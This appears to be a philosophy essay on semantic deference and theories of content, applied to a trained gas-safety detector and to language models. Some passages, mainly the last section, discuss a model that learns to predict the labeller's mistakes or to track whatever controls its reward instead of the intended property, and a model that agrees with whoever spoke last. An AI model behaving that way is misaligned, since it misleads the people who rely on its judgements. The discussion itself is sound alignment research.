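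Woodfield also found a problem with the idea that a speaker can borrow a word's meaning from a particular person. A boy, Alf, learns the word "synecdoche" from a teacher who mistakenly uses it for metonymy, a wider class of figures of speech. Alf says that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. A linguist tells him that it contains very few, and Alf gives in. If Alf had borrowed his teacher's meaning, his first remark was about metonymies, and almost nobody would accept what follows from that, which is that he and the linguist never disagreed and he never changed his mind.

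The same thing could happen in the plant. If the inspector took "safe" to mean "below the legal exposure limit", R_inspector("safe") would mean that too. A toxicologist who pointed out that people were falling ill below the limit would be talking about a different property, so the agent would have no reason to listen.

*Semantic Deference and Groundedness* (Thuns, 2020) adopts a repair that separates two kinds of deference. People defer *epistemically* when they take someone's word for a fact, and *semantically* when they let others determine what a word means. Alf takes his teacher's word about Cicero, but defers to rhetoric experts as a group for the meaning of "synecdoche". Likewise, if a patient's doctor is good at spotting arthritis but has false theories about it, the patient doesn't adopt those theories every time she uses the word.

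The repair makes x a whole profession, which makes groundedness hard to defend, because experts are also willing to revise how they use a word in light of what other experts find. Three scientists studying a disease might each defer to the other two about different aspects of it, making the chain of deference circular. Thuns concludes that groundedness could hold only if speakers were allowed to defer to an idealised future community. He considers this too great a concession and rejects the thesis.

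The agent's trainers would presumably want x to be everyone who understands harm from bad air, rather than one inspector. But the 1,000 labels don't determine x. An agent that defers to the inspector and one that defers to the profession would approve the same rooms until the inspector and the profession disagreed about what "safe" means.

### Sharing a word without deferring

Cappelen and Deutsch argue in *Reference Without Deference* that externalists should drop deference altogether. They point out that neither Putnam nor Burge used the word in his classic paper. They read Putnam as making a point about knowledge, that someone who wants to find out whether a ring is gold may have to ask. They think Burge's argument needs only the stipulation that "arthritis" means something else in the second community, and that it would work just as well with the name of a doorman in Hoboken, whose parents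 needed no expertise to choose the name.

They also find it hard to say who the experts are. A leading arthritis specialist who speaks only Mandarin has no influence on the English word "arthritis", and a linguist may know all about the word but nothing about joints. English-speaking doctors are the obvious candidates, but a doctor could have learned the word wrongly. Counting only doctors who use it correctly assumes that something else has already determined which use is correct.

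Cappelen and Deutsch then give counterexamples in the style of Kripke. Someone who takes a religious guru to be the authority on arthritis still refers to arthritis, as does someone who knows who the experts are but refuses to defer to them on political grounds. People also talk about tallness, though there are no experts on it. Cappelen was once on a plane with all the world's experts on quotation, and the word "quotation" would have kept its meaning even if a crash had killed them all.

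Finally, Cappelen and Deutsch reject Kripke's condition that each new user of a name must intend to keep its reference. In their example, Alfred, an anarchist, hears from a neighbour that a noisy baby is called Alpha. He has read Kripke and has trained himself never to form such intentions, but he is still talking about the baby when he complains that Alpha screams all night. Their own view, which they call *pure externalism*, explains shared reference by causal connections among speakers and things, without requiring any particular attitude. They don't expect anyone to find a neat list of conditions.

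The Alfred case is convincing against the view that deference requires conscious intentions, but less so against the view that it requires dispositions. If his neighbour told him that the screaming came from another baby, an ordinary Alfred would stop blaming Alpha. Cappelen and Deutsch expect this reply, and stipulate that Alfred avoids whatever behaviour a rival theory identifies as deference. But if nothing anyone told him could make him stop calling the screaming baby "Alpha", it would no longer be clear whether he was talking about Alpha or using the name for whichever baby was keeping him awake.

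Pure externalism would also make it easy for an agent to refer to safety, because a causal history would be enough. That history doesn't make the agent inclined to accept correction. The person who refuses to listen to doctors still refers to arthritis while continuing to make mistakes about it, and an agent could do the same with safety.

### Coordination instead of deference

Schroeter and Schroeter keep the connection with other speakers but give it a different role. They contrast their view with a *matching model*, on which two people share a concept only if they have the same criterion for what falls under it. The matching model can accommodate Burge and Putnam if deference is part of the criterion. For example, Putnam's criterion for an elm might be "whatever satisfies the criteria that the relevant experts associate with 'elm'".

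This has the awkward result that Putnam and the tree experts he defers to have different concepts of an elm, because the experts don't use that criterion. Putnam's own concept may also change whenever he changes his mind about which experts to trust.

On the alternative *binding model*, two uses of a word express the same concept if the right sort of causal history connects them, much as descent connects members of a family. Memory and reasoning connect one person's uses, so someone thinking about the evening star doesn't have to check that each new thought concerns the same object as the last. Conversation connects different people's uses. When the doctor says that arthritis affects only the joints, Bert immediately takes this to be about the thing he was complaining of. He would also take a guru's claim that doctors know nothing about arthritis to be about that same thing.

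The connected uses form a tradition, and reference belongs primarily to the tradition as a whole. Bert inherits that reference despite his odd beliefs. This is only a default, since a tradition's reference can change over time, as it did with "Madagascar".

Schroeter and Schroeter favour the binding model but describe their paper as a comparison rather than a full defence. One advantage they mention is that people can give up any particular belief about a topic, including who the experts are, without changing the subject. "Safe" seems to work like this. People who once thought asbestos insulation was safe later decided they had been wrong, not that the word had changed meaning.

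The agent in the plant is only weakly connected to this tradition. The inspector's labels link it to past uses of "safe", but it can't understand remarks, so it can't take a toxicologist's remark to be about the property it has been judging. Language models can understand remarks, and most of the debate about machines and borrowed reference concerns them.

### Do a language model's words refer?

A language model learns by predicting text and may never have had contact with an apple, which raises the worry that its word "apple" isn't about apples. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) responds by comparing two cases. In the first, ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, a logic student named Luke texts the same sentence to someone. He has read one short article about the mathematician Giuseppe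 Peano, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is mistaken.

Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. The text used to train a language model has the same history. Critics say that a model receives only forms, and that forms alone don't determine what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these forms have a history, which can determine reference whether or not the model has access to it. They imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is text on a screen. If Izzy learned to converse, most people would accept that his words referred.

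They don't claim to have settled the matter. They also ask only whether the *words* refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

As Mandelkern and Linzen note, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for bare language models. On Butlin's view, what a system represents depends on its function. A system that only continues text needs to represent only text, whereas a chatbot that sorts patients by urgency has to represent their symptoms accurately. Once a chatbot has concepts of symptoms, using our language can give those concepts the content of our words, even though the chatbot has never experienced the symptoms itself.

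A system passes the test for deference if it is disposed to change how it uses a word to match people who know better. Suppose a chatbot calls a pen mark on someone's skin a "tattoo" and the user corrects it. The chatbot passes if it then changes how it uses the word. Developers have good reason to build a medical chatbot this way, because using words in its own way would make it worse at its job. The distinction between chatbots and language models is now less clear, because developers train language models further to answer questions and complete tasks, which makes them more like Butlin's chatbots.

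### Whether borrowing takes an intention

Kripke's condition on passing a name along is an obstacle to this line of argument, because a model may not intend anything. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some very light intention may be necessary, such as a child's implicit aim of using words as others do. They leave open whether a language model can have one, and cite the philosopher Gary Ostertag for the argument that it can't.

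Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for the same negative answer. They call Mandelkern and Linzen's condition *weak deference*: a speaker who acquires a word by interacting with a community gets the meaning it has there. They don't think this is enough to determine what a word means when someone uses it. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention helped determine what "bat" meant.

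Deferential concepts don't require a conscious intention to defer. A reader who learns the name "Peano" from a web page defers implicitly, because she acquires a concept from the page, can combine it with her other concepts, and uses the name because she has that concept. If she later called her pet aardvark "Peano", a second concept would explain that use.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a language model can't have even implicit intentions of this kind. Software splits the model's input into *tokens*, which may be fragments of words, and represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers). The token "bat" gets the same vector whether the writer meant the animal or the cricket bat. The model then learns only which tokens follow which. It has no way to register that its tokens stand for language rather than, say, amino acids.

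The point about vectors holds only for the first step of the computation. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes how each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, then updates a token's representation using the tokens around it. So "Paris" has a different internal state in a sentence about the Louvre than in "Paris, Texas". This gives a model the means to distinguish two meanings of "bat", but it doesn't show that the model intends either of them. However, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, and experiments can look for such connections. The direction for harmfulness that Zhao and colleagues intervened on in chat models is at least the right sort of candidate.

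Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald had suggested that a model's outputs could inherit meaning from its training text, as a photocopy of *Silent Spring* inherits meaning from the book. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model, unlike a copier, composes new text instead of preserving the original. They then imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar and word statistics as English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would end up with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and give the same outputs. They conclude that models are not causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

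An externalist can accept all this and still hold that the outputs refer, because the two models are duplicates with different histories, like the agents in the two chemical plants.

Training history alone can't settle whom a shared name refers to. In a 2021 book, Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed that a system's term can refer to the dominant causal source of the information it received with that term in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text about a Muhammad concerned a famous boxer, then on that proposal a model telling another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. Something about the present conversation has to determine which part of the training history is relevant.

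Rhee, a physicist, explains that selection by replacing the single link between word and object with a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, distinctions, inferences and corrections that people use to keep talking about the same thing. "Paris" has one profile as a capital and others as a city of museums or a town in Texas. In his account, human practice leaves traces of these profiles in text, training turns the traces into numerical relations, and context activates the relevant ones. Rhee concludes that models may refer in a derivative way, through language, without human understanding.

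Rhee's account does more to explain how a model could stay on topic than how it could be wrong. A detailed profile of "safe", with all the usual associations and contrasts, could still be a frozen copy of how people used to talk. Rhee includes corrections in the profile, but a model might store a record of past corrections without being open to new ones.

### What is left when training stops

The disagreement is about whether borrowing a word's reference requires something in the borrower or depends only on the word's history. A pure externalist requires only the history, which a model never loses. Everyone else requires the borrower to be correctable in some way, and for a language model, the place to look for that is the training process.

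For each position in a text, the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities p(v). Rhee gives the standard formula for how the training error changes with each score:

- p(v) − 1 for the token that the writer actually used;
- p(v) for every other token.

Training moves each score in the opposite direction. Suppose the text reads "arthritis is a disease of the joints" and each word is one token. If the model gave "joints" a probability of 30% and "muscles" 10%, the values are −0.7 and +0.1, so training raises the score of "joints" and lowers that of "muscles". This is repeated over an enormous quantity of text, so the model is corrected by other people's usage far more often than Bert ever was.

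Text prediction differs from Bert's case in whose usage counts. If nine writers put arthritis in the muscles for every one who puts it in the joints, and nothing else in the text distinguishes them, the model minimizes its error by giving "muscles" a probability of 90%. Bert would accept one doctor's usage over that of nine friends. A model can learn that "joints" is the usage in medical textbooks, and further training for accuracy can teach it to prefer that usage, but text prediction alone doesn't guarantee this learned deference to experts.

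The model also has no control over whether it adjusts, because developers choose the text and run the training procedure. Training could count as deference if the borrower's use only has to come to track other people's use, but not if the borrower has to aim at this, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

After training, the weights of most deployed models stay the same between updates. If a model deferred to experts only by tracking their usage during training, only the result of that tracking remains, and the model's usage wouldn't change if doctors redefined "arthritis" tomorrow. But fixed weights alone don't make a concept a frozen copy, because a language model's input can include what experts say. Similarly, suppose a person with severe amnesia, who can't form lasting new memories, learned the word "arthritis" long ago and accepts her doctor's correction for the length of a conversation.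 It would be strange to deny that she means arthritis.

How the model treats the correction therefore matters more than whether its weights change. A model might simply agree with whoever spoke last and tell the next user the opposite, like the person Cappelen and Deutsch mention who thinks that deferring to people just means saying yes to whatever they say. Or it might follow the correction as a rule for this conversation, as players accept the house rules of a card game, without regarding its earlier answers as mistaken. Bert instead took the doctor's remark as information about what he had been talking about all along, which meant that his earlier complaint was false. A model that resembled him would withdraw its earlier verdict, revise other verdicts that rested on the same error, and give a doctor's correction more weight than a stranger's.

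### Telling a model what its words mean

Developers can also try to specify in writing what a model's words refer to. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution, used in training, that describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic writes that it generally has no special definition in mind for words such as "good", "wise" and "ethical". Unless it clarifies further, it means whatever these words normally mean, and their status is whatever the true theory of metaethics (the study of what moral claims are about) implies. It adds that this would be simplest if everyday ethical talk refers to something determinate, but that the truth may well be more complicated.

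On its face, this passage is about how to read the document and doesn't order the model to defer. But a model that followed it would come close to semantic deference to the whole community of English speakers. Anthropic doesn't make itself the x in Recanati's formula, so on this reading Anthropic's mistaken approval of an action would not make the action good. The passage also doesn't name any ethical experts, which avoids the problem of finding them but leaves the model without a rule for deciding whose correction to accept when people disagree.

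Recanati's requirement that deference must end somewhere applies here too. The borrowed word "good" has a definite content only if its ordinary use has one. A clause that defers to ordinary use can't supply that content, and Anthropic leaves open whether it exists.

The statement also reaches the model as text to learn from, like everything else. A model could learn to repeat that "good" means what people normally mean by it while its own judgements depended on some correlate of approval in its training data. A person who says "I mean what everyone means" is believable because they already defer to other people's corrections, and a model would have to do the same for its statement to be believable.

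## What a trained detector represents, according to theories of content

The agent in the chemical plant can't follow a conversation, so it can't get the meaning of "safe" from people who talk about safety. A frog has no words either, but some state in its brain makes it flick out its tongue when a fly passes. Philosophers have proposed several theories of what such a state represents. Most of them want to explain this without relying on anyone's meanings or intentions, since meaning is what they are trying to explain.

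Suppose the agent has an internal state, D, that comes on whenever it rejects a room. At the end of training, D comes on in the 500 rooms that have both the toxic gas and the yellow haze, and in no others. Later someone releases harmless yellow dye in a clean room, and D comes on too. But D stays off in a room full of colourless toxic gas. The trainers would call the first case a false alarm and the second a miss, but both descriptions assume that D is about the gas.

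### The disjunction problem

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. D would then mean "toxic gas or yellow dye", and it would have been right about the dyed room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If a fox can cause the state that cats usually cause in her, the theory implies that the state means "cat or small fox" and that Joan has made no mistake. The theory adds the cause of every apparent error to the state's content, so nothing counts as an error. Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984) gave this difficulty its best-known form, the *disjunction problem*.

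Gas and dye both affect D through yellow light on the camera's sensor, so D might also mean "yellow image". In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober use the term *distality problem* for the problem of explaining why a state represents something out in the world and not a link in the causal chain between that thing and the state. They argue that a theory of content has to solve this problem and the disjunction problem at once, and they examine whether 8 basic theories and 240 hybrids can do so.

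If D represents the image, it is a frozen copy. If D represents yellow haze in the air, a yellow lamp in a clean room can cause a false alarm, but a cloud of yellow dye can't, because it is a yellow haze. The dye causes a false alarm only if D represents something further back in the causal chain, such as the gas.

### What the state indicated during learning

One answer is that the learning period fixes a state's content, and that whatever causes the state later doesn't change it. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) summarises a well-known version of this view from a 1981 book. It starts from a strict definition of information, on which a signal carries the information that something is F only if, given the signal, the probability that it is F is exactly 1. With a lower threshold, information would be lost in transmission. If each of two links in a chain is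 91% reliable, the whole chain may be only about 83% reliable, so it could miss a 90% threshold that both links meet.

Information in this sense can't be false. A fuel gauge that reads "half full" when the tank is empty doesn't carry the information that the tank is half full. Beliefs can be false, so Dretske identified a belief's content with the information that the state behind it developed, through learning, to carry. Suppose a teacher shows a child birds and other things until a state in the child's head responds consistently to birds. If the child then sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the state is active without carrying the information it developed to carry, and the child has a false belief.

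This seems to give the trainers what they want. By the end of training, every room in which D came on contained the gas, so a later response to dye is a false alarm. But all those rooms also contained haze and produced a yellow image.

In a similar case, Dretske asked why a child's concept of water doesn't mean "contains oxygen", since everything the child learns to call "water" contains oxygen atoms. He answered that the content depends on which properties produce the response. Rust and air contain oxygen, so a child who doesn't call them water is not responding to oxygen. D comes on for yellow dye and stays off for colourless gas, so by the same test it responds to yellow and never represented gas, contrary to its trainers' intention.

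D may not even have carried information about the gas, because Dretske required a lawful connection. Even if all the spheres happen to be plastic, a state can carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic. So D carried information about the gas during training if the gas itself produces the haze, but not if the two merely happened to coincide in this plant.

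Fodor objected to relying on the learning period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates his objection with a pupil who mistakes a fox for a dog immediately after finishing a course in recognising dogs. The pupil would have responded in the same way if the fox had appeared just before the course ended, so there is as much reason to say that the pupil learned "dog or fox" as "dog". By the same argument, D would have come on if a dyed room had appeared at the end of training, so dye belongs in its content too.

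A defender of Dretske could reply that the inspector would have recorded the dyed room as safe, and that training would then have changed D. But this reply relies on what the inspector meant to teach, and Dretske wanted to explain content without relying on anyone's intentions. Engineers may not mind relying on intentions, since people give a smoke alarm its meaning by deciding what it is for. By that standard, D means "toxic gas" because the trainers wanted a gas detector. But D would mean this however badly the training had gone, so we can't use this kind of meaning to find out what the agent learned.

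Fodor also complained that there is no clear point at which learning ends. This matters less for a network, because its developers usually know exactly when they stopped adjusting its weights.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, adds a dilemma that arises because real learners make mistakes while learning. Suppose D had also come on in ten clean rooms with yellow lamps before the labels corrected it. Gas would then have been present in 500 of 510 cases, or about 98%, and a yellow image in all 510. If content requires a perfect correlation, D means "yellow image". If 98% is enough, gas is a candidate again, but so are the haze and the image, so the correlations no longer single out one of them.

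### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution ignores the learning period. A fox can make someone think of a dog only because dogs can do so and foxes look like dogs, but dogs don't need foxes in order to have this effect. Fodor took such one-way dependence to be the mark of content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, a state means X if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that Xs cause the state.
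- Anything else that causes the state does so only because Xs do, and not the reverse.
- This dependence holds now, and is not merely a fact about how the causal links arose.

If dye sets off D only because toxic gas does, D means "toxic gas" and is wrong about the dyed room. Dye's effect on D does depend on gas historically, since training would not have linked yellow to rejection if the gas had been absent. But the third condition rightly excludes historical dependence. After Pavlov's training, a dog salivates at a bell only because it first salivated at food, yet its salivating is not a thought about food.

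We can find which links currently depend on others by supposing that each is broken in turn. If the gas lost its haze, it would stop setting off D, but yellow dye would still set it off. The hazy gas would likewise still set off D if the dye were blue and no longer did so. Neither link depends on the other, but both depend on the link between a yellow image and D. D therefore means "yellow image" by Fodor's conditions.

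Adding a second sensor wouldn't make the trainers' reading correct. If the agent also had a chemical sensor that could set off D, each sensor's link would remain even if the other were lost. No link would be fundamental, with the rest depending on it, so D would have no meaning under the theory. The same difficulty arises for people, who can recognise a dog by its look or its bark.

The second condition is hard for any network to meet. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that well-placed electrodes could trigger almost any brain state, whether or not dogs could trigger it. Engineers can trigger a network's internal states much more easily. For example, researchers did not need a harmful request to push chat models' activations in the direction that encodes harmfulness.

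The theory also has trouble with Putnam's Twin Earth cases. If H2O and XYZ affect a state in exactly the same way, breaking either link breaks the other. The dependence then runs in both directions, so the state can't mean H2O alone. The theory therefore can't explain how a concept could refer to only one of two things that its owner can't tell apart.

### What training selected the state to do

*Teleosemantic* theories hold that a state's content depends on functions, usually ones that come from a history of selection, and that the state can misrepresent when something fails to perform its function. A damaged pineal gland, for example, may be unable to secrete melatonin, but secreting it is still the gland's function because earlier glands helped their owners by doing so. Several of these theories count learning as a kind of selection, along with evolution. Reward training fits this description,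 since it strengthened D for its part in earning rewards. D could therefore have the function of tracking gas even if it does so rather badly.

It is hard to say which function D has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dretske's later example of bacteria with tiny internal magnets that guide them down to oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria found oxygen-free conditions by following the magnetic field.

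Reward training leaves the same choice open. D responded to yellow images, and in doing so it responded to haze, kept people away from the gas, agreed with the inspector's labels and earned rewards. All of these were involved in its success. As Buckner observes, reinforcement learning is sensitive only to how well a stimulus correlates with rewards or punishments. In the 1,000 rooms, gas, haze and the label "unsafe" all correlated equally well with them.

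Teleosemanticists have offered ways to choose between candidate contents, mostly using the example of a frog catching prey. For Ruth Millikan, the content of the frog's perceptual state depends on what the part of the animal that uses the state needed to do its job. The tongue needed to catch food, so the state means "frog food". For Karen Neander, the content depends on what the visual system was causally sensitive to, which is something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a plastic pellet has made a mistake on Millikan's account but not on Neander's.

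*Teleosemantics* applies the idea of a user to monkeys, which run into trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. Each call is true when the response helps the monkeys that hear it survive. The gas cannot kill the agent in the plant, however, and only rewards shaped its responses, so rejecting a room succeeded when the record labelled the room "unsafe". That label depended on the gas, but the history of rewards gives no reason to trace the content back to the gas and stop there.

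Neander's approach gives a different answer, which depends on whether the gas produces the haze. She adds that if a system responds to a nearby cause as a means of responding to a more distant one, its state represents the distant one. If the gas produces the haze, D responds to the haze as a means of responding to the gas, so D represents the gas and misrepresents the dye. If a separate leak produces the haze, the gas has no causal influence on D, so D can only represent the haze.

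Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, which enjoy seeing red and climb a hill every morning to look at something red. The trait spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's account, the state that red things set off in the kimu means "no snorf this way". Pietroski thinks this is plainly wrong, because if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go towards it. Millikan accepts that the state has this meaning. If she is right, the kimu have a concept of safety from snorf, even though it would lead them to the snorf in the red flag case.

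Teleosemantics makes content depend on history, so the identical agents in the two chemical plants can represent different things. It also implies that a network whose weights came together by accident would represent nothing, even if it matched a trained network exactly. Donald Davidson's Swampman, a physical replica of Davidson created by chance, raises the same issue for people. Many find it incredible that Swampman would have no beliefs. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that intuitions about such a case are no better a guide to the nature of thought than intuitions in 1700 were to the nature of water.

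### Where revision would lead

Buckner avoids some of these difficulties by considering how a state is likely to change with learning. A three-year-old sees a tiger at the zoo and says "Look at the big kitty!" She has never been able to distinguish cats from tigers, so her past abilities don't show that her concept is about cats alone. But as she learns, she will almost certainly come to apply the concept more accurately to cats. Buckner concludes that her concept already means "cat" and that she was wrong about the tiger.

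On this theory, a state's content in a given environment is the property that error-correcting learning, if it revised the state at all, would most probably make the state better at indicating. The learner doesn't need to know what that property is. When it mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck, it expects quacking and feathers. These don't appear, so it gives more weight to quacking and less to the features that decoys share with ducks. A bad revision produces more errors and tends not to last. Over time the state settles on features that reliably occur together in the environment.

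Buckner excludes supervised learning, in which an outside signal marks a system's answers as right or wrong. Whoever provides the signal must already know what the state is supposed to represent, which is what the theory has to explain. An agent that learned only from the inspector's labels would therefore have no forward-looking content.

Suppose engineers rebuild the agent so that it also predicts what its sensors will register next, including sounds. When D comes on, the agent now predicts that people in the room will cough. Nobody coughs in the dyed room, but people do cough in a clear room with the gas. After enough wrong predictions, the agent gives less weight to yellow and more to other signs of gas. On Buckner's theory, D was already about the gas before this adjustment, and its response to the first dyed room was an error.

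This works only if the haze and the gas sometimes occur separately in the environment. Buckner cites William James, who doubted that people would distinguish coldness from wetness if the two always occurred together.

The theory also suggests an experiment. Ravens guard their hidden food more carefully when another raven is watching, but they might just be responding to the other bird's gaze. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner taught ravens to steal food by watching through a peephole, then let them hide food near an open peephole while a recording of another raven played, with no bird in sight. The ravens behaved as they did when they could see an observer. Buckner takes this to show that they had represented *seeing* all along, although some sceptics are unconvinced. An engineer could likewise teach the agent, in a different task, that a certain alarm goes with injuries. If D is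 about harm and not yellow, the agent should begin to reject rooms where that alarm sounds, without new labels.

Buckner limits forward-looking content to what a learner could eventually discriminate. A state can therefore refer to a gas that the agent cannot detect yet, but not to only one of two gases that it could never tell apart. Buckner suggests that a creature may need language and other people to learn from before it can do the latter, which could connect the theory to Putnam's.

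Revision may also make D track something the trainers don't want. If the agent's most important predictions concern its own reward, it might revise D until D tracks whatever controls the reward, the outcome that Cohen and colleagues warned about. On Buckner's theory, D would have represented whatever controls the reward even while it was still sorting rooms correctly.

### When the weights stop changing

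The theories differ on what D represents once developers stop adjusting the network. The last row of the table covers the rebuilt agent that predicts its sensor readings.

| Theory | What D is about | Its response to the dyed room | After the weights stop changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning period, with Dretske's test of what produces the response | yellow | correct | no change |
| Asymmetric dependence | yellow image | correct | no change |
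| Teleosemantics, by what the user of the state needed | a room recorded as unsafe | error | the function can remain, but D doesn't improve |
| Teleosemantics, by what the state responded to | the gas if it produces the haze, otherwise the haze | error if D is about the gas | the function can remain, but D doesn't improve |
| Forward-looking theory | the gas, if revision leads there | error | D is no longer about the gas |

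On the two theories in the first rows, D has roughly the content of a frozen copy from the start, so holding the weights fixed makes no difference. Teleosemantics allows D to remain a pointer, because D's function comes from its history. Some versions tie a function to *recent* selection, to explain why an emu's wings no longer have the function of flight. On those versions, a network used for years without further training might also lose its function. But Justin Garson argues that selection doesn't require copying, only that some things last while others don't. If he is right, developers who keep one version of a network and withdraw another may be maintaining the functions of the one they keep.

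The forward-looking theory makes the end of training matter most. Buckner quotes Fodor's remark that frogs will keep snapping at pellets forever, whereas a person who swats at something that only looks like a fly can recover from the mistake. On Buckner's view, a frog that can't learn to do better has no forward-looking content, and neither would a network that can't. Suppose engineers copy the rebuilt agent and switch off learning in the copy. Both agents reject the next dyed room for the same internal reasons. On this theory, the agent that can still learn has made a mistake about gas, while the copy has responded correctly to something yellow.

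A language model that adapts during a conversation while its weights stay fixed is a less clear case. Buckner defines a revision as a change in clusters of the network's activity after a prediction error, but Buckner's example is a network that makes such changes by adjusting its weights. A temporary change in activity might count as a revision if it corrected the model's later responses in the same conversation. But it would be a weak basis for saying what the model's concept means in general, because the next conversation would begin without it.

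Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a problem for theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan, which tie a state's content to what it tracks. Nothing in the world may have colours as people experience them, and colour experiences would then all be wrong in the same way. Tracking theories have difficulty allowing for this. A trained network could be in a similar position if its state for "dangerous request" had only ever responded to alarming vocabulary. On a theory that identifies content with what the state responds to, the state would represent alarming vocabulary and detect it without error, even though training had completely failed to produce a detector of dangerous requests.

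Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the disjunction problem. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post, reports that three philosophers connected with Rutgers University regarded the whole attempt to explain content in natural terms as a failure, but the post credits Dretske, Millikan and Fodor with important progress. To count a fixed network's errors as real errors about gas, one therefore has to rely either on a disputed theory that bases content on the network's history or on the people who can still change the network. Developers can retrain it after it approves a poisonous room, and one could treat them and the network together as a single learner that can recover from its mistakes. What D is about would then depend partly on what the developers' corrections respond to.

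## Why labelled examples do not separate the property from the labeller's judgement

Developers usually correct a network by giving it more labelled examples. This may not help it tell the property from the labeller's judgement, because every label depends on that judgement.

### From the strawberry to the button

In Yudkowsky's strawberry example, a strawberry grows on a farm, one person carries it to a pedestal, and a second person sees it, decides that it is a strawberry and presses a button. The AI receives only the button press, the last event in this causal chain.

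The causes closest to the button press predict it best. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither a strawberry nor a belief about strawberries caused that press, so an AI must take banana peels into account to predict every label. If a plastic strawberry fools her, the label fits "whatever makes her think there is a strawberry" rather than "strawberry". Concepts based on causes closer to the press also fit the ordinary cases, because a real strawberry affects the button only by affecting her.

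In the chemical plant, the gas (G) affects the meter reading (M), the reading affects the inspector's judgement (J), and the judgement affects the recorded label (L). Let H(L | X) be the average number of bits it takes to tell someone a label when they already know X. If each stage affects the label only through the next one, then

H(L | J) ≤ H(L | M) ≤ H(L | G).

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. All three quantities are zero if no stage introduces an error.

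An AI can use the later stages only if it understands them, so the problem may appear late, as Yudkowsky points out. A system that knows nothing about the second person's mind might learn the intended concept, then switch to the wrong one once it understands her well enough to predict her mistakes. Trainers who tested only the early version would miss the problem.

### What 20 wrong labels cost

So far the inspector has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that the gas meter reads too low in cold rooms, so the inspector records 20 gas-filled rooms as safe. The other 980 labels are right.

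We can compare two concepts by asking how briefly each lets a learner write down the labels. The learner first describes the concept and then corrects whatever the concept gets wrong. In an efficient code, an event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A learner that uses "harmless air" and expects 2% of the labels to be wrong pays:

- 980 × 0.029 ≈ 28.6 bits for the labels that fit;
- 20 × 5.64 ≈ 112.9 bits for the labels that don't.

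The total is about 141 bits. "What the inspector judges" fits all 1,000 labels and needs no bits beyond its own description, provided the agent knows each room's temperature and can work out what the meter will show. The learner will therefore choose the inspector's judgement unless that concept takes over 141 bits more to describe than "harmless air". The labels are more than 10⁴² times as likely under the inspector's judgement as under "harmless air".

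More labels from the same inspector make this worse. With 10,000 rooms and the same error rate, "harmless air" needs about 1,414 bits of corrections to match the labels, while the descriptions of the two concepts do not get longer. If the inspector makes no errors, neither concept needs corrections, and the choice between them depends on the learner's built-in preferences, or *inductive bias*, such as a preference for short descriptions.

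It matters whether the agent can predict the mistakes. If the inspector's pen had slipped in 20 random rooms, the agent couldn't have told which ones from its readings, and predicting the record would have taken 141 bits under either concept. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a labeller's mistakes *learnable* if the agent's best guess about the labeller's answer sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove, under some assumptions about the task, that if the labeller makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward will repeat them. The theorem doesn't rule out an agent that approves only rooms with harmless air, because that agent would match only 980 of the 1,000 labels. But it would have to prefer that concept strongly enough to give up the other 20 rewards.

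Such a preference might come from concepts the system formed before it saw any labels. Modern systems first learn a great deal by predicting text or images, so the labels might only have to select an existing concept of harmful air. This would at least rule out the absurd patchworks that also fit the labels. Christiano expresses this hope in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, where the existing concept is answering honestly. He also worries that predicting what a human would say is just as natural to learn, especially for a system whose work already involves predicting people.

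A system with a million ready-made concepts can single out any one of them with about 20 bits. Even if "harmless air" took no bits to describe, "what the inspector judges" would therefore take at most 20 more. Encoding one learnable mistake in 1,000 labels takes about 11 bits and encoding two takes about 21, so ready-made concepts would protect the system's preference for "harmless air" against one mistake but not two.

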